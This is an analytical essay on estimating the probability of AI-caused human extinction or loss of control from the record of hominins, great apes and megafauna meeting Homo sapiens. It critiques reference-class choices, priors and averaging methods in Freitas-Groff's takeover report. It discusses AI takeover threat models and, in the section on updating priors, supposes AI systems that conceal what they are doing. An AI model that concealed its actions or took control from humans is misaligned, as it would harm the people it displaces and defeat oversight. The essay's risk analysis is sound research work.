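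11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, so the product is about 52 per cent. Ada and Byron use the same evidence to answer the same question, but their answers differ by 14 percentage points. If they divide the decade into N equal trials, the answer is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

Ada and Byron disagree because they began with different priors. Before seeing any data, Ada gave a quiet decade a 1/2 chance. Byron gave a quiet year a 1/2 chance, which under Laplace's uniform prior implies a 1/11 chance of ten quiet years in a row. The uniform prior is less neutral than it sounds, because it describes a different belief for each length of trial.

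Sevilla and Erdil solve this by replacing the trials with events that happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, so the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). They then need a prior for λ that doesn't depend on the unit of time. The only such prior gives each rate a weight proportional to 1/λ. For example, it puts as much weight on rates between 1 and 10 events per century as on rates between 10 and 100.

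Observing S events in T years multiplies the weight of each rate by λ^S × e^(−λT). The chance of no event in the next t years is the average of e^(−λt) over the new weights:

∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λ(T+t)) dλ / ∫ λ^(S−1) e^(−λT) dλ = (1 + t/T)^(−S)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity and have the same form, except that the top one has T + t where the bottom one has T. The top one is proportional to (T + t)^(−S) and the bottom one to T^(−S), so their ratio is (T/(T + t))^S.

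The formula fails when S is zero, because it then says that no event will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil repair it by adding one imaginary event, much as Laplace's rule adds an imaginary loss and an imaginary survival. They add it when S is above zero as well, since otherwise a record with no events and a record with one would lead to the same forecast. The rule becomes

P(no event in the next t years) = (1 + t/T)^(−(S+1))

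For the quiet decade, S is 0 and both T and t are 10, so the chance of another quiet decade is 1/2. The seismologists would approach this limit by dividing time into shorter and shorter trials.

If the clock starts at the first known event, the exponent changes from S + 1 to S, because that event was certain to be in the record and adds no information about the rate. For the same reason, a palaeontologist who dates the start of an encounter from the first extinction in a region should leave that extinction out of the count.

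The correction matters most when there are few events. Using only the three latest Chilean earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more, the first in 2010, Sevilla and Erdil estimate a 62 per cent chance of another before 2030. Laplace's rule applied to months gives 76 per cent. Using the 14 such earthquakes since 1906, they get 56 per cent, and Laplace's rule applied to years gives about 60 per cent. Counts of hominins and apes are closer to the three-earthquake case.

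For an encounter with one loss after 5,000 years, the new rule gives a 2 per cent chance of loss in the next 50 years (1 − 1.01⁻²), close to the 1.6 per cent from the hazard calculation. If AI acts 100 times as fast, t becomes 5,000 years and the chance is 75 per cent. The rule no longer depends on an arbitrary trial length, but it still requires a speed for AI and assumes a constant rate.

### When to start the clock

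The estimate also needs a start date. No living species of great ape has died out, so S is zero, and the chance that at least one of the seven dies out within 50 years is 50/(T + 50). If the count starts 200,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed, this chance is 0.025 per cent. If it starts 125 years ago, on the grounds that modern guns, mining and large-scale logging are recent, the chance is 29 per cent.

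The next table adds two dates in between. Its last column gives the chance for any one species, assuming all seven have the same hazard. It pools their histories, so 125 years of seven species count as 875 species-years.

| Start of the clock | At least one great ape species lost in 50 years | A given species lost in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years ago | 0.025% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 years ago | 0.5% | 0.07% |
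| 500 years ago | 9% | 1.4% |
| 125 years ago | 29% | 5.4% |

Every row uses the same record of losses, yet the estimate changes by a factor of more than 1,000. Humanity is a single species, so the last column is the relevant comparison. The middle column is for conservationists interested in the whole group.

The apes faced less danger for most of the 200,000 years, when few people lived near them and nobody had a gun, so the length of the record is not reassuring. The later start dates are more reasonable, but a forecaster should choose one for a reason she could give before seeing the result. She should also consider other evidence, such as the fact that fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans remain, which neither the 0.025 nor the 29 per cent estimate reflects.

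The rule becomes unreliable if the starting date is too recent. Ten years without a loss would give an 83 per cent chance of a loss in the next 50 years, almost entirely because of the imaginary event. Sevilla and Erdil warn against using the rule when the record is much shorter than the forecast or there is good reason to expect a long wait. In those cases they recommend an informed prior, such as Davidson's lower starting probability.

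The formula therefore can't be applied to AI in the most direct way. Humanity has not yet lived alongside AI that surpasses it in general, so T is zero, and as T approaches zero the formula gives a probability of loss that approaches 100 per cent, which an absence of data can't justify. The timescale has to come from the species record, with some assumption about how its years convert into years of AI.

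### Freitas-Groff's two clocks

Freitas-Groff makes this conversion in two ways, by counting biological years and by counting computations. He uses each to estimate how much of a newcomer's eventual effect would occur within ten years and within fifty.

On the biological timescale, AI moves at the pace of a living species. *Homo sapiens* caused practically no extinctions in its first 50 years, so every case based on humans contributes zero. Freitas-Groff doesn't think exactly zero is realistic, but he gives it considerable weight because AI might need a lot of real time to persuade or kill large numbers of people. For invasive mammals, he assumes a constant rate of damage over the 200 years they have typically been in their new homes, so about a quarter of the damage would happen in the first 50 years.

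The computational clock assumes that an intelligent being causes extinctions in proportion to the computations it has performed. Freitas-Groff took an estimate of the computations in a human life from *Biological Anchors* (or Bio Anchors), a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He combined it with population figures to estimate how many computations all humans had performed by the time of the megafauna extinctions. He then used Cotra's forecast of AI development to ask whether AI would add at least that many within ten years of its arrival.

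He estimates a 24.7 per cent chance that AI will get through the whole human total of computations in the first ten years, so he counts 24.7 per cent of the megafauna effect as falling within that period. This does not mean that AI would do a quarter of the damage. For the extinctions of the modern era, which came after many more human computations, his preferred figure is 22.2 per cent. Within fifty years, he counts the whole effect in both cases.

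For fifty years, he describes giving the two clocks equal weight. The 50 per cent loss of megafauna species then becomes

0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 50% = 25%

The same weights would turn the 80 per cent risk for hominins into about 40 per cent.

His published averages don't quite follow these weights. In his summary, the average extinction rate across the species cases is 8.9 per cent for the newcomer's whole lifetime, 6.7 per cent for fifty years and 1.6 per cent for ten. With equal weights, the fifty-year figure should be roughly half the lifetime figure, but it is only a quarter lower, and invasive mammals contribute too little to explain the difference. The computational clock therefore seems to have had more weight than he describes. The document's detailed section also gives a different fifty-year average, 8.2 per cent.

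A more basic problem with the computational clock is that most of the computations in a human life have nothing to do with hunting or clearing land, and one person with a rifle can kill far more animals than one with a spear while thinking no harder. Counting computations accounts for the possibility that AI could think quickly and run as many copies, but not for the time it would need to act. The biological clock has the opposite flaw, because it allows for no time saved by fast thinking. Averaging the two clocks is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about AI's speed, though no evidence favours equal weights over, say, 80 and 20.

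### What happened to Cotra's forecast

In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train AI that matches human abilities, and when developers could afford it. The report's central forecast fell in the 2050s. Two years later, she moved her own median forecast to about 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) finds that Cotra's forecast put AGI too late mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual improvement was about 200 per cent. Effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Putting the newer figures into Davidson's later version of the model gives a forecast of AGI in 2030.

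Readers had noticed the weak point much earlier. In a comment under *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra's 2022 revision, one reader asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled only every two and a half years, when newer data suggested it doubled every year.

She has also had to correct more recent forecasts. In January 2026, she predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March, a model had reached about 12 hours, and in the blog's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) likewise moved the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

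These changes may not raise the 24.7 per cent. Freitas-Groff counted computations, and Cotra's forecast was fairly close on spending and hardware prices, which largely determine how many computations AI performs. Her main error was about how much AI gets out of each computation. If efficiency should count, AI would catch up with the human total sooner. But better algorithms also let developers build such AI with less computing, so it would start further behind. Someone would have to redo the calculation to find out which effect is larger. The fifty-year figure can't rise on the computational clock, which already includes the whole effect.

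An earlier arrival has a clearer effect on forecasts with a fixed end date. The estimates in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* are for 2070. If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2053, the time in which it could cause a loss by then increases from 17 years to 40. For an AI that acts 100 times as fast as early humans did in the 5,000-year encounter, this raises the chance of loss by 2070 from 42 to 72 per cent. At human speed, the chance rises only from 0.5 to 1.3 per cent.

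### Extinction rates from all causes

A forecaster could avoid the question of speed by basing the extinction rate on how long species normally last. The philosopher Toby Ord does this in *The Precipice* (2020) to estimate the risk of human extinction from natural causes. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* lists his yearly rates, which the next table converts to risks over 50 years.

| Species | Extinctions per million years | Chance in 50 years |
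|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | 5 | 0.025% |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 2.5 | 0.013% |
| *Homo habilis* | 2 | 0.01% |
| *Homo erectus* | 0.6 | 0.003% |
| A typical mammal | 1 | 0.005% |

A species' extinction rate is one divided by its lifetime. For Neanderthals, a rate of five per million years corresponds to a lifetime of 200,000 years. If they lasted from 430,000 to 40,000 years ago, the rate is about half as high. The disappearance of *Homo habilis* may not have been a true extinction.

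These rates average over a species' whole existence, so they are far below any figure for an encounter. Neanderthals spent almost all of their time without *Homo sapiens* in Europe, then disappeared within a few thousand years of its arrival. An 80 per cent risk of extinction over 5,000 years is a hazard of about 320 per million years, 64 times the rate Ord gives for Neanderthals. His rate is suitable for estimating the chance that a human species dies out in an ordinary half-century, but the second species argument concerns the half-century after a more capable newcomer arrives.

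Steinhardt writes that about 34 per cent of all mammals died out between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, when humans were spreading. His background rate, which matches Ord's for a typical mammal, would predict about 4 per cent. The 34 per cent can't be right for all mammals, since Svenning and colleagues found that only 4.5 per cent of continental species disappeared over a longer period. It probably describes large and medium-sized mammals, for which Freitas-Groff also gives 34 per cent.

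At a constant hazard, 34 per cent over 40,000 years is equivalent to 0.05 per cent over 50 years, about ten times the background rate. This rate is closer to the danger from a newcomer than Ord's rates are, but it still includes extinctions caused by climate. It also averages over thousands of years before people reached the Americas, where many of the animals lived, so the hazard after people arrived must have been higher.

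Extinction rates from all causes are more useful for judging whether a newcomer caused an extinction. At five extinctions per million years, Neanderthals would have had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying out in the 5,000 years after *Homo sapiens* arrived if the two events were unrelated. This estimate could be too low if an unusually harsh climate or a shrinking population had already put Neanderthals at greater risk.

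## How much each choice changes the implied AI risk

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* is the fullest published attempt to turn the species record into a probability. Its species class contains 17 estimates of the share of species that a newly capable species exterminates, ranging from 0 to 67 per cent. None of them covers the hominins. Their average depends on how he derives some of the estimates from others and which kind of average he uses.

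### Dividing by the other apes

Four of the estimates describe what humans have done, or may soon do, to other animals. Freitas-Groff gets ten more by dividing these four by the number of great ape or primate species, or by the number of genera.

| Share of animals lost | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
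| Megafauna genera | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2% by species, 4% by genus | 0.04% by species, 0.2% by genus |

The great ape average for megafauna species, for example, is (50% + 7 × 0%)/8, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven living great ape species. He chose primates because they have large frontal lobes, often use tools and resemble humans in other ways. He also thinks his totals of 8 great apes and 450 primates roughly match the number of species with brains as large for their bodies as a whale's or a gorilla's.

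This calculation treats each newcomer species as one trial. A large animal that meets *Homo sapiens* has a 50 per cent chance of loss, while one that meets a great ape picked at random has a 6.25 per cent chance. The lower figure suits someone who knows only that a clever newcomer is coming. Before humans existed, an observer who had watched apes evolve would have had little reason to expect the next ape to cause a mass extinction.

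A forecaster thinking about AI that surpasses people knows more than that observer did. Dividing the implied risk by eight amounts to assuming that AI has a 1 in 8 chance of being as destructive as *Homo sapiens* and would otherwise be harmless. Dividing by 450 lowers that chance to 1 in 450, which is hard to defend for AI more capable than any human. Freitas-Groff thinks humans are probably the most useful comparison. The forecaster could instead choose her own probability that AI would be as destructive as *Homo sapiens*. If she chose one half, the implied risk would fall from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

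The divisor also depends on how biologists classify apes. The eight species belong to four genera, so dividing by genera instead of species doubles the projected loss of mammals from 2 to 4 per cent, although the animals and their losses are the same.

If each newcomer counts as one trial, the forecaster also needs to estimate how many AI newcomers will arrive. Suppose ten AI systems arrive, each with an independent 6.25 per cent chance of exterminating humanity. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9375¹⁰, or 48 per cent, which is almost as high as the original 50 per cent before it was divided by eight. Freitas-Groff noticed a similar effect in his work on AI incidents, where his estimate of extinction risk rose by one or two orders of magnitude when he gave every AI company, patent or publication its own constant risk. He calls the assumption of independence unrealistic, and systems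 that share a design and training data would probably behave alike, but treating AI as a single newcomer is also an assumption.

The last three estimates are for invasive mammals: 0.58 per cent for a predator's effect on island birds, zero for a herbivore's, and 0.31 per cent for an invasive mammal's effect on species in general. These are also rates per newcomer, so at the first rate an island that received five predators would lose about 3 per cent of its bird species.

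### Two averages of the same estimates

After adjusting for AI's speed, Freitas-Groff reports a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.69 per cent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.524 per cent for the first fifty years after AI arrives. The arithmetic mean is about thirteen times the geometric mean, though both summarise the same estimates.

His geometric mean uses odds, which are the probability of a loss divided by the probability of no loss:

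odds = p / (1 − p)

To combine n estimates, he multiplies their odds together, takes the nth root to get the geometric mean, and converts the result back into a probability. For example, probabilities of 50 per cent and 0.11 per cent have odds of 1 and 0.0011. The square root of their product is about 0.033, or a probability of 3.2 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25 per cent. If the lower estimate were ten times smaller, the arithmetic mean would still be 25 per cent, but the geometric mean would fall to 1 per cent.

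The next table shows which estimates create the gap. It uses the estimates for a newcomer's whole lifetime and weights them equally, which Freitas-Groff does not do.

| Estimates included | Number | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | 12% | 1.8% |
| Without invasive mammals | 14 | 14% | 3.0% |
| Without invasive mammals or the average primate | 9 | 22% | 14% |
| Humans alone | 4 | 42% | 40% |

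The two means nearly agree for humans alone but diverge when the divided estimates are added. The four human estimates make up more than 80 per cent of the sum of all 17, so adding many tiny estimates lowers the arithmetic mean only by increasing the number the sum is divided by. In a geometric mean, a very low estimate lowers the result as strongly as a very high one raises it. The geometric mean also depends on what replaces the zero for herbivores. Freitas-Groff uses the lowest estimate above zero, but using one in a million would lower the geometric mean of all 17 from 1.8 to 1.3 per cent without noticeably changing the arithmetic mean.

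The choice between the means should depend on how the estimates relate to one another. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who put the probability of a claim at 1 and 10 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 5.5 per cent, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2 per cent. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, then 5.5 per cent follows from the rules of probability, because there is a half chance that the probability is 1 per cent and a half chance that it is 10 per cent.

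Freitas-Groff's arithmetic mean of 6.69 per cent is easier to defend than his geometric mean of 0.524 per cent. His species estimates are mostly rival assumptions about whether AI would act like *Homo sapiens*, an average ape or an average primate, and the arithmetic mean suits that kind of uncertainty better. The geometric mean has a good record at combining people's forecasts. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues found it more accurate than the arithmetic mean for some 1,300 forecasters answering 69 questions about geopolitics. But each of those forecasters could have known something the others didn't, so several low forecasts together were stronger evidence than one. The 6.69 per cent still depends on how much weight the undivided human figures receive.

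Both figures come from the document's summary. Its section on species gives 8.24 and 0.907 per cent for the same fifty years. A later copy, saved in November 2025, still contains both pairs of figures. The arithmetic mean for a newcomer's whole lifetime is also higher in the species section, at 11 per cent instead of 8.9. In both places the fifty-year mean is 75 per cent of the lifetime mean, so the time adjustment can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that Freitas-Groff changed the weights on the individual estimates and updated only one part of the document.

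### The share of resources a newcomer takes

Freitas-Groff also measures how much of the world a capable newcomer takes from other species. Humans use about half of all land, or 15 per cent of the Earth's surface including the oceans. People and their domesticated animals make up 4 per cent of animal biomass but only 0.016 per cent of all living matter. Wildlife populations have declined by an average of 69 per cent since 1970. He also extrapolates the growth in land use to 100 per cent. He then divides all these figures by the numbers of apes and primates, as before.

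The arithmetic mean is 12 per cent for a newcomer's eventual share and 6 per cent for the first fifty years. The geometric mean for the first fifty years is 0.014 per cent, more than 400 times lower. Part of this gap may be due to an error. The smallest reported value for the eventual share is about 1.5 in 10 billion, but dividing the lowest listed figure, 0.016 per cent, by 450 gives a number more than 2,000 times larger.

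He interprets the result as the fraction of the future's value that a superhuman AI would determine, which is a share rather than a probability. An expected share of 6 per cent could mean that AI is certain to control 6 per cent of the world or that it has a 6 per cent chance of controlling everything, but only the second case includes any chance of complete disempowerment.

People use half the land, and measuring risk by that share gives a much lower figure than scoring each incumbent by whether it lost control. All seven other great ape species count as losses by that second test. Who controls its own forest matters more to a gorilla than how much land people use overall. The fall in wildlife populations is closer to what the incumbents experienced, but it is an average of declines in many separate populations and does not measure how much humans took.

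### Freitas-Groff's conclusion

Freitas-Groff combines several classes, including the species class. The table gives his fifty-year mean for each class he uses to estimate extinction risk.

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that might have seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.29% | 0.065% |
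| Incidents involving present AI systems | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| His overall average | 3.75% | 0.032% |

He gives the species class the most weight, followed by the other extinction threats. His headline average for extinction by 2070, roughly 0.03 to 4 per cent, matches the two figures in the last row, so most of that hundredfold range comes from the method of averaging rather than uncertainty about what happened to the animals. His estimates from the individual approaches range more widely, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

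The figure for earlier inventions is high, given that none of them caused extinction. Freitas-Groff used Jeffreys' rule, which gives his highest estimate, 6.3 per cent, after about seven inventions without a catastrophe. The rule gives the same number for the seven surviving great ape species. With so few cases and no losses, the result depends more on the rule than on the inventions or apes.

Freitas-Groff concludes that history is compatible with a wide range of probabilities and that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large." He finds existential risks in the single digits or low double digits, in per cent, consistent with the record. An extinction risk of around 50 per cent or more requires choosing cases very selectively, because only the share of megafauna that humans wiped out gives a figure that high. He suspects that humans are a special case, but adds that they are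 also the most intelligent case, so a superintelligent AI could threaten people more than people have threatened other species.

### Changing one choice at a time

The hominin count allows a simpler test of how much each choice matters. The baseline is the 80 per cent risk that Laplace's rule gives for a whole encounter when Neanderthals, Denisovans and *Homo floresiensis* all count as losses to *Homo sapiens*. Each row of the table changes only one choice. The rows are sorted by change in the odds, largest first, because a rise from 80 to 92 per cent looks small in percentage points but nearly triples the odds.

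| Change from the baseline | Calculation | Implied risk | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over 450 primate newcomers | 80% / 450 | 0.18% | Divided by 2,200 |
| Cover 50 years of a 5,000-year encounter, with no speed-up | 1 − 0.2^(50/5,000) | 1.6% | Divided by 250 |
| Average over eight great ape newcomers | 80% / 8 | 10% | Divided by 36 |
| Count 18 species of *Homo* with one loss | 2/20 | 10% | Divided by 36 |
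| Attribute none of the three losses to *Homo sapiens* | 1/5 | 20% | Divided by 16 |
| Add seven great apes as survivors | 4/12 | 33% | Divided by 8 |
| Attribute only one loss to *Homo sapiens* | 2/5 | 40% | Divided by 6 |
| Add seven great apes as species that lost control | 11/12 | 92% | Multiplied by 2.75 |
| Use Jeffreys' rule | 3.5/4 | 87.5% | Multiplied by 1.75 |

The choice between Laplace's and Jeffreys' rules has the smallest effect. Treating the three hominins as perfectly correlated also matters little, since it only halves the odds. A prior belief that losses are rare can matter far more, and a strong enough one lowers the baseline to 3.9 per cent.

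Most of the changes lower the estimate because the baseline, three losses in three cases, is already near the top. The table therefore understates how much the definition of a loss matters. Adding the apes gives an estimate of 33 per cent if they count as survivors and 92 per cent if they count as having lost control, a 22-fold difference in the odds. For the apes alone, the same change in definition raises Laplace's estimate from 11 to 89 per cent and multiplies the odds by 64.

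In the attribution rows, a hominin killed by climate counts as a survivor. If the forecaster leaves such cases out instead, a single loss attributed to Homo sapiens becomes one loss in one trial rather than one in three, and Laplace's rule gives 67 per cent instead of 40. A forecaster who thinks climate killed all three hominins gets 20 per cent by counting them as survivors. Leaving them out means there are no trials, so the rule gives its starting value of 50 per cent. Neither figure is based on any case of a newcomer displacing another species.

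Some of these changes alter the question being asked. A risk of 1.6 per cent over fifty years is compatible with a risk of 80 per cent over 5,000 years, and a high risk of losing control is compatible with a low risk of extinction. Two people whose estimates differ only in these ways may be forecasting different things. They really disagree if they answer the same question but differ over which species met *Homo sapiens*, what killed them, or whether AI belongs with humans or with apes in general. Fossils and DNA could narrow the disagreement about which species met *Homo sapiens*, but they can't show what AI would resemble, the choice that had the largest effect in the table.

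### Combining the choices

Three forecasters who each make several of these choices can end up very far apart.

Anna worries about loss of control. She counts the three hominins and seven great apes as losses in all ten cases and uses Jeffreys' rule. She also expects AI to act a hundred times as fast as early humans, so a whole encounter fits into fifty years. Her estimate is 10.5/11, or 95 per cent.

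Ben counts only extinctions caused by the newcomer. He attributes one of the three hominin losses to *Homo sapiens* and treats the seven apes as survivors, which gives a risk of 2/12, or 17 per cent, for a whole encounter. He expects AI to act ten times as fast as early humans, so his risk over fifty years is 1 − (10/12)^(500/5,000), or 1.8 per cent.

Carla uses one loss in 18 species and assumes no speed-up. Her estimated risk of 10 per cent for a whole encounter becomes 0.1 per cent over fifty years.

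Anna's odds are about 20,000 times Carla's, though no single change to the baseline moved the odds by more than a factor of 2,200. The effects in the table can't be combined by multiplying them, so anyone combining choices has to redo the calculation. For example, the fifty-year window divides the odds by 250 when the starting risk is 80 per cent, but by only about 105 when it is 10 per cent.

Carla's estimate is the hardest of the three to defend, because she counts species that never met *Homo sapiens* and assumes that AI would act no faster than Stone Age hunters. Anna's is internally consistent, but it shouldn't be used in an argument about extinction, because all seven ape species she counts are still alive.

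### Using the number as a prior

To adjust a base rate for what is known about AI itself, Freitas-Groff recommends asking what change in the odds each further argument implies. In symbols, for a piece of evidence E,

odds after E = odds before E × P(E | loss) / P(E | no loss)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if AI will cause the loss, divided by its probability if AI won't. Suppose researchers find that advanced AI systems often conceal what they are doing. A forecaster thinks the chance of this finding was 60 per cent if AI will cause the loss and 20 per cent if it won't (the figures are invented). The ratio is 3, so she triples her odds.

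If she began at 10 per cent, her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. If she began at 80 per cent, her odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, or 92 per cent. The next table also shows the effect of reassuring evidence of the same strength.

| Starting probability | After evidence three times likelier if AI is dangerous | After evidence three times likelier if AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
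| 10% | 25% | 3.6% |
| 80% | 92% | 57% |

The starting point still matters a great deal after one such finding. To move from 10 to 80 per cent, she would have to multiply her odds by 36. Three independent findings of this strength would bring her to 75 per cent, and four would bring her to 90.

A forecaster must avoid using the same evidence twice. If her prior comes from what *Homo sapiens* did to other hominins, she can't also update on the tendency of more intelligent species to displace less intelligent ones, because that restates the same record. She also shouldn't update on evidence about how soon AI will arrive, because the base rate already assumes that it has arrived. She should update on the fact that humans design AI, and how far this lowers her risk estimate depends on how well she thinks developers can control what they build.

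Freitas-Groff told a reader that, after such adjustments, his final probabilities were all higher than the priors in his report, although the work had made him think extinction was less likely than he had previously thought.

### Whether such a wide range is informative

The whole range of estimates supports Freitas-Groff's argument that the risk from AI is not a "Pascalian" threat, one that matters only because a tiny probability is multiplied by an enormous loss. Nearly all the estimates that treat AI as comparable to *Homo sapiens* are well above that level. The range can also show people where they disagree. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent and someone who puts it at 80 may agree about Neanderthals and differ only over whether to count species that never met *Homo sapiens*.

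A forecaster can also average across the choices she is unsure about. If she gives a 30 per cent weight to the baseline, 30 per cent to the version with one attributed loss and 40 per cent to the 18-species count, her estimate is

0.3 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%

A decision-maker sometimes won't need a single risk estimate. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever the risk over an encounter exceeds 5 per cent, it is worth adopting whether the estimate is 10, 40 or 80 per cent.

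The case against these estimates is that their range comes mostly from the choices of the people doing the counting. Every estimate in the hominin table uses much the same small set of bones and DNA. Averaging the estimates does not solve this, because the weights are another choice. Later evidence may not bring people into agreement either. If Anna and Carla both accept the finding with a likelihood ratio of 3, Anna's estimate rises from 95 to 98 per cent and Carla's from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. They would need much more evidence to reach similar views, and by then the evidence about AI would matter far more than anything they had learned from the species count.

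This objection is a convincing reason not to treat any one figure as a measurement. It is a weaker reason not to use the figures at all, because some choices are better than others regardless of the risk they imply. A count of encounters should leave out species that never had one, and a forecast of extinction should not count living apes as losses. Applying both rules removes the 1 in 18 count and the 92 per cent, but still leaves a range of 20 to 87.5 per cent for a whole encounter, even before considering how much AI would resemble *Homo sapiens*. Anyone who rejects the count entirely still has to start from some probability and defend it.
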